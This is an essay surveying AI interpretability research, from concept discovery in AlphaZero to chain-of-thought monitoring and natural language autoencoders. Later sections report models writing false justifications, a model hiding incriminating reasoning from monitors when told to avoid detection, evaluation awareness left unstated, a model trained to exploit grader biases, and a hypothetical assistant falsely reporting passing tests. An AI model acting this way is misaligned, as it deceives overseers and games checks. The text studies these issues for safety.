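Chess is a good test case because people have studied the game for centuries and programs have been stronger than any person since the 1990s. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, without any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* nevertheless found that researchers could accurately read many human chess concepts from its network. The network's concepts overlap a good deal with human ones here, even though training did not reward it for playing like a person.

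Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied another network, which has 270 million weights and plays at grandmaster level, in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025). They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper layers. They describe this as a drift towards "alien representations", which may be too strong. The later layers have to choose a move, and the network may drop the information about the centre once it has used it, or store it in a form that is harder to read. The fall in accuracy also doesn't show that the deeper layers contain concepts people can't learn.

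### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in M − H and tried to teach them to people. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that can be passed on and used for a task, and represent it as a vector *v* in the network's activations, with as few nonzero numbers as possible.

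To find these vectors, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero prefers in a position with worse lines it considered and rejected. Some concepts are things a plan tries to increase, such as the activity of the pieces. For these, they looked for a vector that satisfies

v · (activations in the preferred line) > v · (activations in the rejected line)

at each step. For concepts that a plan tries to avoid, they reversed the sign. They used positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, with the stronger version 75 rating points ahead (enough to score about 61% against the weaker one). This favours ideas that AlphaZero learned late.

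They then filtered the candidate concepts in two stages. First, they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrate a concept, and kept the concept only if that version then did better on new positions of the same kind. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. Next, they kept a concept only if directions found in AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct its vector better than directions found in human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

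Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each worked on three or four concepts. They first solved puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Each phase had about four puzzles per concept. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

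| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

(The published table gives 6 points for the fourth grandmaster, but the counts work out at 9.)

In one puzzle, the grandmaster made a natural developing move with a bishop. AlphaZero first put the bishop on a different square, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then moved it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn left Black's king exposed, so White could give up the queen, usually worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six together. Without the pawn's advance, the sacrifice would have lost the game. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of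 four new ones afterwards.

The players did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. If the teaching had no effect, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about one time in nine. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. But whole-number changes with that average and that split would have a standard error of at least about 0.3. The gain may well be real, but the evidence is weaker than the published figure suggests. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

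The grandmasters also had no comparison group. For the AI students, the researchers made one by training some of them on random positions from AlphaZero's games. All the grandmasters studied the chosen concepts, so nobody knows how much they would have improved after studying other AlphaZero games or after more practice. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may have primed the players to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves in general, but think this is less likely for players who already look for such moves.

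It is also hard to say what the players learned. Schut and colleagues write that it may not be clear what the puzzles for one concept have in common. A player who recognises new instances of a concept has partly grasped it by Strevens's later standard, even if the player can't describe it. To meet Wilkenfeld's standard, the player would need a compact idea that generates the right moves, and the experiment can't distinguish having such an idea from having a vague sense that unusual sacrifices are worth considering.

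Whatever they learned wasn't alien, because people could learn it. The method was unlikely to find alien concepts, since it kept only those that a weaker AI player could pick up quickly from examples. The discarded candidates aren't evidence of alien concepts either, because many were probably familiar ideas or applied to only one position. The five concepts on which nobody improved might have been too hard for people, but with about four puzzles per concept, chance explains those results just as well.

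### New words for machine concepts

Grandmasters can learn from examples because they already know so much about chess. In other fields, people may need a way to talk about a machine's concept before they can learn it. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim propose coining words for human concepts that people want to teach machines and for machine concepts that people need to learn. A good word should be general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative.

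A language model represents each word as a vector. The researchers add a new word and train only its vector, on examples of the concept. In their first demonstrations, one new word controlled the length of a model's answers and another made the answers more varied.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, with Oyvind Tafjord, reported more experiments later that year in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They trained new words for flattery, wrong answers and other concepts, including some from AxBench, and then asked the model what the words meant. To check a description, they replaced the new word with it in the prompt and measured whether it had the same effect. This tests whether people can express the concept in ordinary language. A description that passes may still not be a faithful explanation of the concept, because it only has to produce similar behaviour.

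Some of the synonyms the model suggested made no sense to people but worked on the model. For a word trained to produce one-sentence answers, it suggested "lack", and asking for a "lack" answer did make its replies shorter. No English speaker would expect "lack" to have this effect, but anyone can understand the concept once they know what the word does.

These experiments mostly began with concepts that people had chosen, such as flattery, so they show that people can teach a model a word for something people already understand. It is harder for people to learn a concept from a model. Someone who types a new word and gets the intended effect may understand the concept no better than someone who uses "gloobish" to mean whatever makes a red light flash. A better test would be to train a model to use a new word for a distinction that only the model makes, show people examples of the word in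 use, and check whether they can apply it correctly to new cases.

### Learning from a model in conversation

Kim, Hewitt and three colleagues suggest in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) that language models could do the teaching themselves. In conversation, the model would work out what the user knows and explain itself accordingly. It could also notice a misunderstanding and try another example, which a list of feature labels can't do. Schut and colleagues suggest something similar for chess, where players could try their own moves and see how AlphaZero responds.

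Kim and colleagues accept that a conversation with a model may be less complete than an examination of its internals. They consider conversation less suitable for high-stakes safety work on models that might be deceptive, because it relies on the model's cooperation. It is also hard to evaluate, since the user's replies shape the explanation and each user gets a different one.

They argue for a research programme but don't show that people learn more this way. A conversation that adapts to the user might teach better than the written explanations Hong and Roth tested, or it might only be more persuasive. Testing users on new cases, as Schut and colleagues did, would help to tell the difference.

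Such tests could show that people can learn a concept, but a failure wouldn't prove that they can't. The teacher may have chosen bad examples, the learner may have needed more time, or the right notation may not exist yet. If able people kept failing with good teachers and plenty of time, while other machines learned the concept easily, that would be evidence that people can't grasp it. Researchers haven't yet run a test like this.

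## Should a model be understood in terms of beliefs, goals and reasons?

A grandmaster might say that AlphaZero put its bishop on an odd square because it wanted Black to push a pawn and expected this to expose the king. People explain one another's actions this way, usually without knowing anything about brains. The explanation is easy to follow and needs no new vocabulary. But it could be wrong, since the grandmaster might give the same explanation whatever was going on inside the program.

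### Three ways to predict a system

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. People who take the *physical stance* use the system's physical make-up and the laws of physics. People who take the *design stance* ignore the make-up and assume that the system will do what it was designed to do. They can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains gears or a chip, but they need the physical stance to predict what it will do when pumped full of liquid helium.

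From the *intentional stance*, people treat the system as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. For example, they might expect a chess computer to leave a knight alone because it knows that taking it would lose a rook. By default, they assume the system believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and that it has had a chance to learn. They attribute a false belief to it only when they have a special explanation, such as an illusion or a lie.

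Dennett finds that the strategy also works on clams, thermostats and even lightning. He holds that a believer is just a system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively.

The strategy can mislead people who attribute the wrong goal to a model. Someone who thinks the Breakout network wants to clear the bricks, for example, will wrongly expect it to aim at the last few. Someone who assumes it wants to meet the ball will predict its moves much better, but the assumption adds nothing to a one-sentence description of how the network works.

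### When a pattern is real

Critics asked whether such beliefs exist or are only a convenient fiction. In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett compares them to centres of gravity, which are abstract but useful enough to take seriously.

Dennett illustrates the point with a picture made of 900 dots, in blocks of ten black and ten white, with some printing errors. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending the rule and a list of the wrong dots usually takes fewer bits. Ten bits are enough to pick out one dot, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so nine errors add only 90 bits to the rule. If every dot is as likely to be wrong as right, the rule saves nothing. Dennett calls a pattern real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot record, whether or not anyone can find it. Wilkenfeld's account of understanding uses a similar measure, but it also requires a description that a person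 can use.

On this view, attributing beliefs is justified when it predicts a lot with very little work, even if some of the predictions are wrong. Dennett says that in chess the intentional stance can usually rule out only about 90% of the legal moves, but that would still narrow 30 legal moves to three.

Dennett calls his position mild realism. Jerry Fodor expected to find beliefs as sentence-like structures in the brain, and Paul Churchland denied that beliefs exist. Dennett looks for a pattern in behaviour, which can exist whatever mechanism produces it. Lancaster University's course notes *Instrumentalism 2* give the example of Mary, Ruth and Sally. Ruth copies Mary's design and Sally has a different one, but all three are the same intentional system, much as the clock and pizza networks both do addition.

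### Solving for beliefs, desires and meanings together

A single action fits many combinations of beliefs and desires. Suppose a chess player turns down a certain draw and starts an attack that will either win or lose. Count a win as 1 and a loss as 0. If a draw is worth 0.5 to her, the attack makes sense only if she thinks her chance of winning is above 0.5. If only a win will keep her in the tournament, a draw is worth 0 to her, and the attack makes sense even if she thinks her chance is 0.1. We can't tell from the move alone whether she expects to win or just has no use for a draw. She could tell us, but only if we know what her words mean, and to learn that from scratch we need some idea of what she believes when she uses them.

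Davidson called the task of working all this out together *radical interpretation*. His interpreter has only the subject's behaviour as evidence, but in David Lewis's 1974 version the interpreter can use every physical fact about the subject, including what happens inside the subject's head.

Even with all the facts, the interpreter needs a rule for choosing between solutions. Davidson's rule was to assume that most of the subject's beliefs are true. As Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Lewis's interpreter also attributes to Karl the mistakes that the interpreter would have made with the same evidence and training. These rules could give different results for a language model. If its training texts repeated a popular myth, Lewis's rule would lead us to expect the model to believe it.

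Lewis didn't think anyone could carry out the task in practice, because nobody knows enough about a person's brain. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that researchers have nearly all the relevant facts about an AI system's computations. They may also need facts about its surroundings, because on a common view in philosophy, what a state represents depends partly on what it is connected to in the world. Claude, for example, had to draw on its memory of the Atari games to say what a network's inputs stood for.

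### A log of a model's thoughts

Chalmers wants researchers to build a system that keeps a "thought log", a record of an AI system's *propositional attitudes* over time. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that it is hot outside. An attitude is a way of relating to a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it to be true, or giving it a probability, called a credence. A chess program's log might list the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the new goal of making that move, and then the move. A fuller log would also include the reasons for each entry and the mechanism behind it.

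Labelled features aren't enough to identify a model's beliefs and goals. If the features for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing which proposition the model represents isn't enough either. A lending system that represents a group of people as often being refused loans might have learned a fact about the world, or it might be aiming for that result.

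No log could include all of a model's attitudes, because anyone who believes that it is raining is also committed to "it is raining or the moon is made of cheese", and to endless similar claims. Chalmers suggests recording only the attitudes that are active at the time, or letting people search for the ones they care about.

Existing methods supply parts of a log. Researchers have used causal tracing to look for facts in a model, such as "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris", and then edited them. But the method handles one fact at a time, and the edits don't always carry over to related prompts. A model edited to place the tower in Rome may still fail to complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower".

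Probes work well in small, artificial worlds. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello and could read from its activations whether, for example, a given square held a black tile. When researchers changed the activations to represent a white tile instead, the network made moves that suited a white tile. Jiahai Feng and colleagues used separate probes for names, countries and which name goes with which country, and recovered facts such as "Greg lives in Italy". To train these probes, researchers must know which propositions are true, which is easy for a board game but much harder for the real world.

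Sparse autoencoders could reveal thoughts that nobody planned to look for, but they mostly find concepts. They might show that "Australia" and "hot" are active without showing whether the model represents Australia as hot. A chain of thought contains whole propositions, sometimes with goals and probabilities, but it can be unfaithful and leave out important steps.

Chalmers finds that these methods have so far dealt mainly with belief-like states and reveal little about goals. A log could also be easy to read but wrong. The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* raises the possibility that a tool for explaining activations will report that a model was "reasoning about being evaluated" when the activations contain no such reasoning.

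### What would make an internal state a belief?

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for belief. A state can meet each of them by degrees, and the more fully it meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief.

- **Accuracy:** the state is mostly right about things the model should know.
- **Coherence:** it stays consistent when sentences are negated, combined or reworded. If the credence in a sentence is 0.9, the credence in its negation should be about 0.1.
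- **Uniformity:** researchers can read the state in the same way across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on the state when it produces its output.

A probe's accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether it has found a model's beliefs. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to distinguish true sentences from false ones, and the probes were more than 80% accurate on one set of common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to 40–60%, even for probes trained on some negated sentences. The probes had detected something that usually goes with truth in simple sentences.

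Other properties, such as being easy to check online, could distort a probe's results in the same way. Researchers can measure accuracy only on questions with known answers, so they can't use it to check what a model believes about, say, free will or string theory.

Researchers can check whether a model's credences are coherent without knowing the answers themselves. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a model's credences in "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. But an internal state that tracks what most Westerners believe, rather than what the model believes, could also pass many such checks. To test whether the model uses a representation in its reasoning, researchers could change its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, then see whether it recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella for a walk in the rain.

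The uniformity criterion is partly for people's convenience. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model would still have beliefs in some sense if it tracked the truth differently for each subject, but people would struggle to find them. Herrmann and Levinstein also accept that language models may have no states that meet the four criteria, and they think talk of beliefs would then be much less helpful.

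### Why look at behaviour as well?

Herrmann and Levinstein look inside models partly because they think a model's behaviour reveals little about its beliefs. Economists can find out what people believe by paying them for accurate forecasts, but a language model has no use for money. In 2024 Herrmann and Levinstein could also say that models did little except produce text, but that reason is weaker now that models write and run code, send emails and use other tools.

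Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that evidence from inside a model can't settle what its states are. Someone cleaning a gun treats it as loaded without believing it is. The philosopher Michael Bratman calls this *acceptance*. An accepted assumption can guide action and fit with a person's other assumptions, so a state could do well on the four criteria and still not be a belief. Acceptance depends on what is at stake, whereas belief responds to evidence and should stay the same across situations. To tell them apart, researchers have to vary the stakes and the evidence separately, which current probing experiments aren't designed to do.

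Intentions raise a similar problem. Iwan Williams studied evidence about how Claude writes rhyming couplets. Even when the model seemed to have settled on "hat" as the final word, "cat" still influenced the line, which Williams took to suggest that the model wasn't committed to its choice. Friedman and Duede reply that people who intend to do something often keep a backup plan, and that this can affect how they carry out their original plan.

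They compare this with research on electric fish, which find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in an electric field. Scientists first studied the fish's responses to signals that covered the whole body. By watching the fish hunt, they learned that such signals mainly came from other fish, while prey produced much more local ones. They discovered the filtering mechanism only when they tried local signals.

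For language models, Friedman and Duede recommend varying the training, the prompt, the available tools and the earlier conversation. They also ask for *severe* tests, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. One of their examples is a 2025 study by Jiayi Geng and colleagues, who asked models for their views and observed related choices. For instance, they observed whether a model that had commented on a ban on single-use plastics would pick disposable or reusable cutlery. After the models debated or read about such issues, both their stated views and their choices often changed.

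This is useful to know before letting a model work on its own for hours. But the study doesn't show whether the models changed their beliefs or just went along with the conversation, a distinction Friedman and Duede say matters. They reply that the result can be stated without mentioning beliefs. They also concede that results from one setting may not carry over to another, and that a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being observed. In that case, as the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed, researchers may learn more by intervening on its activations. Friedman and Duede's argument is a good reason to combine behavioural evidence with evidence from such interventions, but a weaker reason to put behaviour first.

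### Human assumptions and the problem of deception

Describing a model in terms of beliefs and desires may bring in human assumptions. Patricia and Paul Churchland considered these terms too crude even for describing people. Researchers can also find what they expect to find. In the Othello work, probes gave very different results depending on whether researchers classified the tiles by colour or by whether they belonged to the player whose turn it was. Someone who had tried only colour, the more natural description for a human, could have drawn the wrong conclusion about how the network represents the board.

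But some questions about AI systems are hard to ask without this vocabulary. Suppose a coding assistant reports that all the tests passed when two failed. It may have misread the results, it may be lying, or it may be playing a character in a story, and the false sentence is the same in each case. Williams and colleagues explain that philosophers usually define deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief, and lying as asserting something one doesn't believe. An engineer who wants to detect either from a model's activations has to look for beliefs and intentions, or for something that plays a similar role.

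One could instead define deception by its effects, for instance as output that predictably misleads users. That definition would be enough for some regulations. But it would count an honest error that misleads everyone as deception, and it gives researchers no reason to look inside the model.

Chalmers suggests a compromise in which researchers define "generalised" attitudes that don't require a mind, in the sense in which a thermostat represents the room as being at 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. They can then refine these categories as they learn more. Such attitudes seem to be enough for the coding assistant, where an engineer needs to know whether the model represented the tests as having failed and whether misleading the user served one of its goals. Using them doesn't justify assuming that the model's states resemble human beliefs in other ways, such as by lasting into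 the next conversation.

### Is an account of the mechanism enough?

Someone who knows how the Breakout network moves the paddle would learn nothing more from a description of the network's goals.

Dennett thinks that a purely physical account of people would miss something, even if it predicted everything they did. In a passage quoted in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, he contrasts an Earthling who predicts people from their beliefs and desires with a Martian who calculates their physical paths. Without the intentional stance, the Earthling's success would look "marvelous and inexplicable", because so many different physical events can produce the same result. Dennett's view also implies that people could understand a good deal about a model without knowing its mechanism.

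Chalmers thinks that the same behaviour can have several good explanations, and that one based on the algorithm will often predict it best. But such an explanation may be too hard for people to follow, may miss general patterns, and won't give the system's reasons. Herrmann and Levinstein's answer depends on what researchers find. If no state meets their criteria for belief, an account that leaves out beliefs may lose very little. Friedman and Duede would want to know how the mechanism behaves in realistic settings, whether or not it involves beliefs.

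Explanations in terms of beliefs, goals and reasons can be compatible with a causal explanation. Suppose a model refuses to give betting tips because it represents the user as a child. Thousands of different activation patterns might represent this and lead to the same refusal. On Strevens's account, an explanation should mention that the model represented the user as a child and omit the exact activation values, which made no difference to the refusal. Researchers would still have to show that changing this representation changes the answer.

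## Can AI systems do the understanding on people's behalf?

The quickest way to find out why a model refused to give betting tips is to ask it. Language models write fluent explanations and can work through far more activations than a person. Another AI system, or the model itself, might one day give a safety team a good account of the model that no person could give. Whether anyone would then understand the model depends on how reliable such accounts are and on what people gain by accepting them.

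Models can be wrong about how they do even simple arithmetic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One route through the network estimated the total at about 92. A parallel route computed the last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

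The mismatch arises because the model learned to describe addition from people's written descriptions of it, and nothing in its training required the description to match its own method. People also misreport why they do things. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings tended to prefer the rightmost pair, but none gave its position as a reason.

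### What a model can put into words

Researchers at Anthropic have since looked for the internal states that a model can report. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), they calculated, for each word in a model's vocabulary, the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to produce that word, now or later. They averaged this over a thousand texts to pick out concepts that the model could name in a suitable context. No more than about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at a time, and they account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares them to the small part of brain activity that people can describe, which includes planning to go shopping but not adjusting their posture.

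This small part has a large effect on what the model reports. In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the model's representation of each concept into a reportable part, which accounted for 6–7% of the variation, and a remainder. When they swapped the reportable part for that of another concept, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

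That result follows partly from the method, because the researchers chose the directions for their effect on words. Their experiments on reasoning are more informative. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model represents "spider" without writing it. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 90 questions like this, swapping the reportable part of the unspoken step changed the answer as expected 61% of the time, compared with 28% when they swapped the rest of it.

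Other tasks don't depend on the reportable part. When the model continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it breaks each line in about the right place, but no number appears among its reportable concepts. If someone asks how long the lines are, a number does appear, and the model might answer "46". Replacing the concept of the forties with that of the sixties then changes the answer to "65", but doesn't change where the model breaks its lines. A model's report can therefore be correct even when the representation behind it doesn't control the behaviour.

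Something similar may have happened with 36 and 59. On a longer calculation, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Claude Opus 4.5 represented 21, 42 and 49, in that order, in reportable form. So a model may be able to report its intermediate results but not how it reached each one. The researchers couldn't tell whether models do arithmetic on small numbers outside the reportable part or whether the researchers' method misses those numbers. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) also suggests that models can monitor only a small subset of their activations.

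### Reading the chain of thought

Even a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, can leave out something that influenced the answer. In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). When the researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often wrote false justifications.

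These percentages may understate how faithful the reasoning is. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in 2026 that a hint can influence the written steps without appearing in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures.

An incomplete record may be good enough for safety. A model's *monitorability* is how well an observer can identify particular things about its actions, such as whether it will cause harm. In July 2025, about forty researchers called the monitorability of chains of thought a new and fragile opportunity (TNW, 2026).

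The results over the next eight months were fairly encouraging. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that most leading models were "fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable" and that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had little control over what they wrote in their reasoning.

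OpenAI's tone had changed by September, when it released GPT-6 Astra. Its *Safety overview* (2026) said that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. Most of the evidence came from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection, and Astra violated safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. OpenAI still concluded that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

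Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied how much models can do without written reasoning and how well they can control that reasoning. They call these measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect models to become harder to monitor as they grow more capable. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was already harder to monitor than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

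Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes Astra as a looped transformer, which passes activations through the same layers several times so it can do more computation between written words. Some experts were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps.

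### Turning activations into text

If a model doesn't write down what matters, another model might be able to read it from the first model's activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built at Anthropic. Its two parts both start as copies of the model under study.

The first part, the verbaliser, receives one set of activations, taken from a single layer at a single word. The researchers insert these numbers into its prompt where a word would normally go, and it writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second part, the reconstructor, receives only the description and predicts the original numbers. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, and adjusts the reconstructor to predict the numbers more accurately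 from those descriptions.

The score compares the reconstruction with a simple guess:

score = 1 − (squared error of the reconstruction) / (squared error of guessing the average activation)

Suppose the activation is two numbers, 4 and 3, and the average activation is 2 and 2. Guessing the average gives an error of 2² + 1² = 5. If the reconstructor produces 3 and 3, its error is 1² + 0² = 1, and the score is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. The real calculation averages both errors over many activations, each with far more numbers. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

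A description can score highly if it carries a lot of information about the activations, even if it is false or unreadable. In some early runs, the verbaliser's text became garbled while its score rose. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both parts on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalised the verbaliser for straying too far from its starting point. They also checked whether the two parts were using a private code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

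The descriptions still contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser's description included a specific chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims about general themes were more reliable than details, as were claims that recurred from word to word. But training didn't reduce the rate of false claims about the input text, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check against the text itself. They had no way to check claims about the model's internal reasoning.

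They also admit that the verbaliser is "fundamentally a black box". Nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given sentence, and the verbaliser might add inferences of its own. A probe or a sparse autoencoder is a much simpler calculation, so it is less likely to add information that isn't in the activation. The descriptions also cover only what a model represents at one point, not the algorithm it follows.

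Interventions provide some evidence that the descriptions concern real causes of the model's behaviour. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the verbaliser's text suggested that the model planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's activations. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead, but this worked only about half the time.

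The system also found signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was in a test when it didn't mention this in its written reasoning. The researchers looked for such signs in 16 evaluations. In ten of these, the signs appeared in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned the suspicion. Only two of 50 ordinary coding sessions showed the signs, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The signs became less common when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic. The researchers warn against reading the percentages as the model's actual degree of suspicion.

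### AI agents as investigators

AI systems already do much of the work in interpretability research. GPT-4 described neurons in 2023, and AI agents wrote the descriptions that Tigges and colleagues tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 a whole investigation to carry out. It examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to act on 47 strange preferences, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Haiku had learned from invented research documents that the programs grading models during training reward these habits. To succeed, the agent had to discover that Haiku knew it was exploiting the graders' mistakes.

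Agents with a natural language autoencoder could do this without seeing any of Haiku's training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. They revealed features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

The experiment's setup favoured the method in some ways. The researchers chose a layer where earlier work had located the idea of biased graders, and the idea didn't appear when they used a later layer. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. When agents could search only the documents from the first stage of training, they did well by searching for terms such as "reward model", and the autoencoder gave no benefit. It also didn't significantly help the agents find more of the 47 habits. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the final reports, using rules that the researchers had adjusted to match two people's judgements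 of 22 reports.

### Accepting an explanation from an expert

Suppose a reliable AI interpreter reports that a lending model refused an applicant because it took him to be a student. A bank manager who believes the report may well know why the model refused the applicant. People get most of their knowledge of medicine and history from experts in the same way.

But the manager may not understand the refusal. Alison Hills argues that someone who understands why something is so can explain it in their own words and draw the right conclusions about similar cases. A manager who can't do this has to ask the interpreter again if the next applicant is a student with a wealthy guarantor. He is like Strevens's student, who knows from a teacher that Newton's laws entail Kepler's but can't see how.

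Expert testimony can also lead to understanding, since students learn to use the explanations teachers give them. People can follow the two routes by which Claude adds 36 and 59, and they would understand them just as well if an AI system had explained them. Interpretability by conversation aims at this kind of teaching. An interpreter that only gives verdicts is more like Wilkenfeld's button, which leaves the person who pushes it with little understanding, however good the answers are.

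The interpreter might meet some of the philosophers' tests for understanding. If it can predict a network's behaviour from a short description and apply that description to new cases, it can do what Wilkenfeld asks of a person who understands. But anyone who accepts that a machine can understand in this way would have to say that the interpreter understands the network and the manager doesn't.

### Can a group understand what no member does?

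In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors. Their specialties were so different that none of them could have produced or fully checked the result alone. Hardwig thought that either people can know things without having the evidence themselves, or the group knows something that no single member does.

A similar argument applies to understanding. A team of physicists can explain its result, predict what would happen if part of the detector failed, and design the next experiment. If understanding consists of these abilities, the team understands its result, even if no member could do all of this alone. A team of people and AI systems could understand a large language model in the same sense.

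The comparison with the physicists is strongest when the team members divide the work. Each physicist understands one part and enough about the neighbouring parts to ask sensible questions and notice a suspicious answer. If an AI interpreter supplies the entire account and people only pass on its conclusions, the team can still answer every question, but only because one member can. It would then be more accurate to say that the interpreter understands the model than that the team does. People who reject the idea of group understanding would say that even the physicists have only 99 partial understandings and good reasons to trust one another.

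### Who checks the interpreter?

An AI interpreter is usually a neural network that nobody fully understands. If people need it to understand the original model, they seem to need a second interpreter to understand the first, then a third to understand the second, and so on.

People trust human experts without examining their brains, so this regress doesn't rule out every kind of trust. They rely on the expert's record and on other experts who would object to a mistake. An AI interpreter can also build a record, but only on questions with known answers. Independent second opinions may be hard to get if the available models resemble one another. The verbaliser begins as a copy of the model it describes, so it may share that model's blind spots. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention that a model with a hidden trigger may be unable to describe the trigger, although other methods can detect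 it.

A British test shows how an AI checker can go wrong. The UK's AI Security Institute had GPT-6.2 Astra look for violations by GPT-6 Astra in a simulation. The checker missed 19% when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought, Exame reports. OpenAI's documentation doesn't give the number of cases or explain why the checker did worse with the extra text, and other research has found that such text sometimes helps. The institute warned that models from the same family may make the same mistakes. OpenAI had temporarily asked the institute to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models, which the institute says made its evaluations less effective.

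The regress stops wherever people can check an explanation without trusting its source. Finding the factors of 10,403 by trying each prime number in turn takes 26 divisions, but anyone told that they are 101 and 103 can check this with one multiplication. Some explanations of networks are also easier to check than to find. Astra and Claude had to analyse thousands of weights to turn the Breakout network into code, but researchers could compare the code with the network by running both. Compact proofs go further, because a simple program can check a proof no matter who found it.

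Fraser-Taliente and colleagues encountered a similar case with a real model. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. The verbaliser's descriptions suggested that the model had inferred, from very little evidence, that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers guessed that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the replies in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. By then it hardly mattered how the verbaliser worked, because they had used it only to decide where to look.

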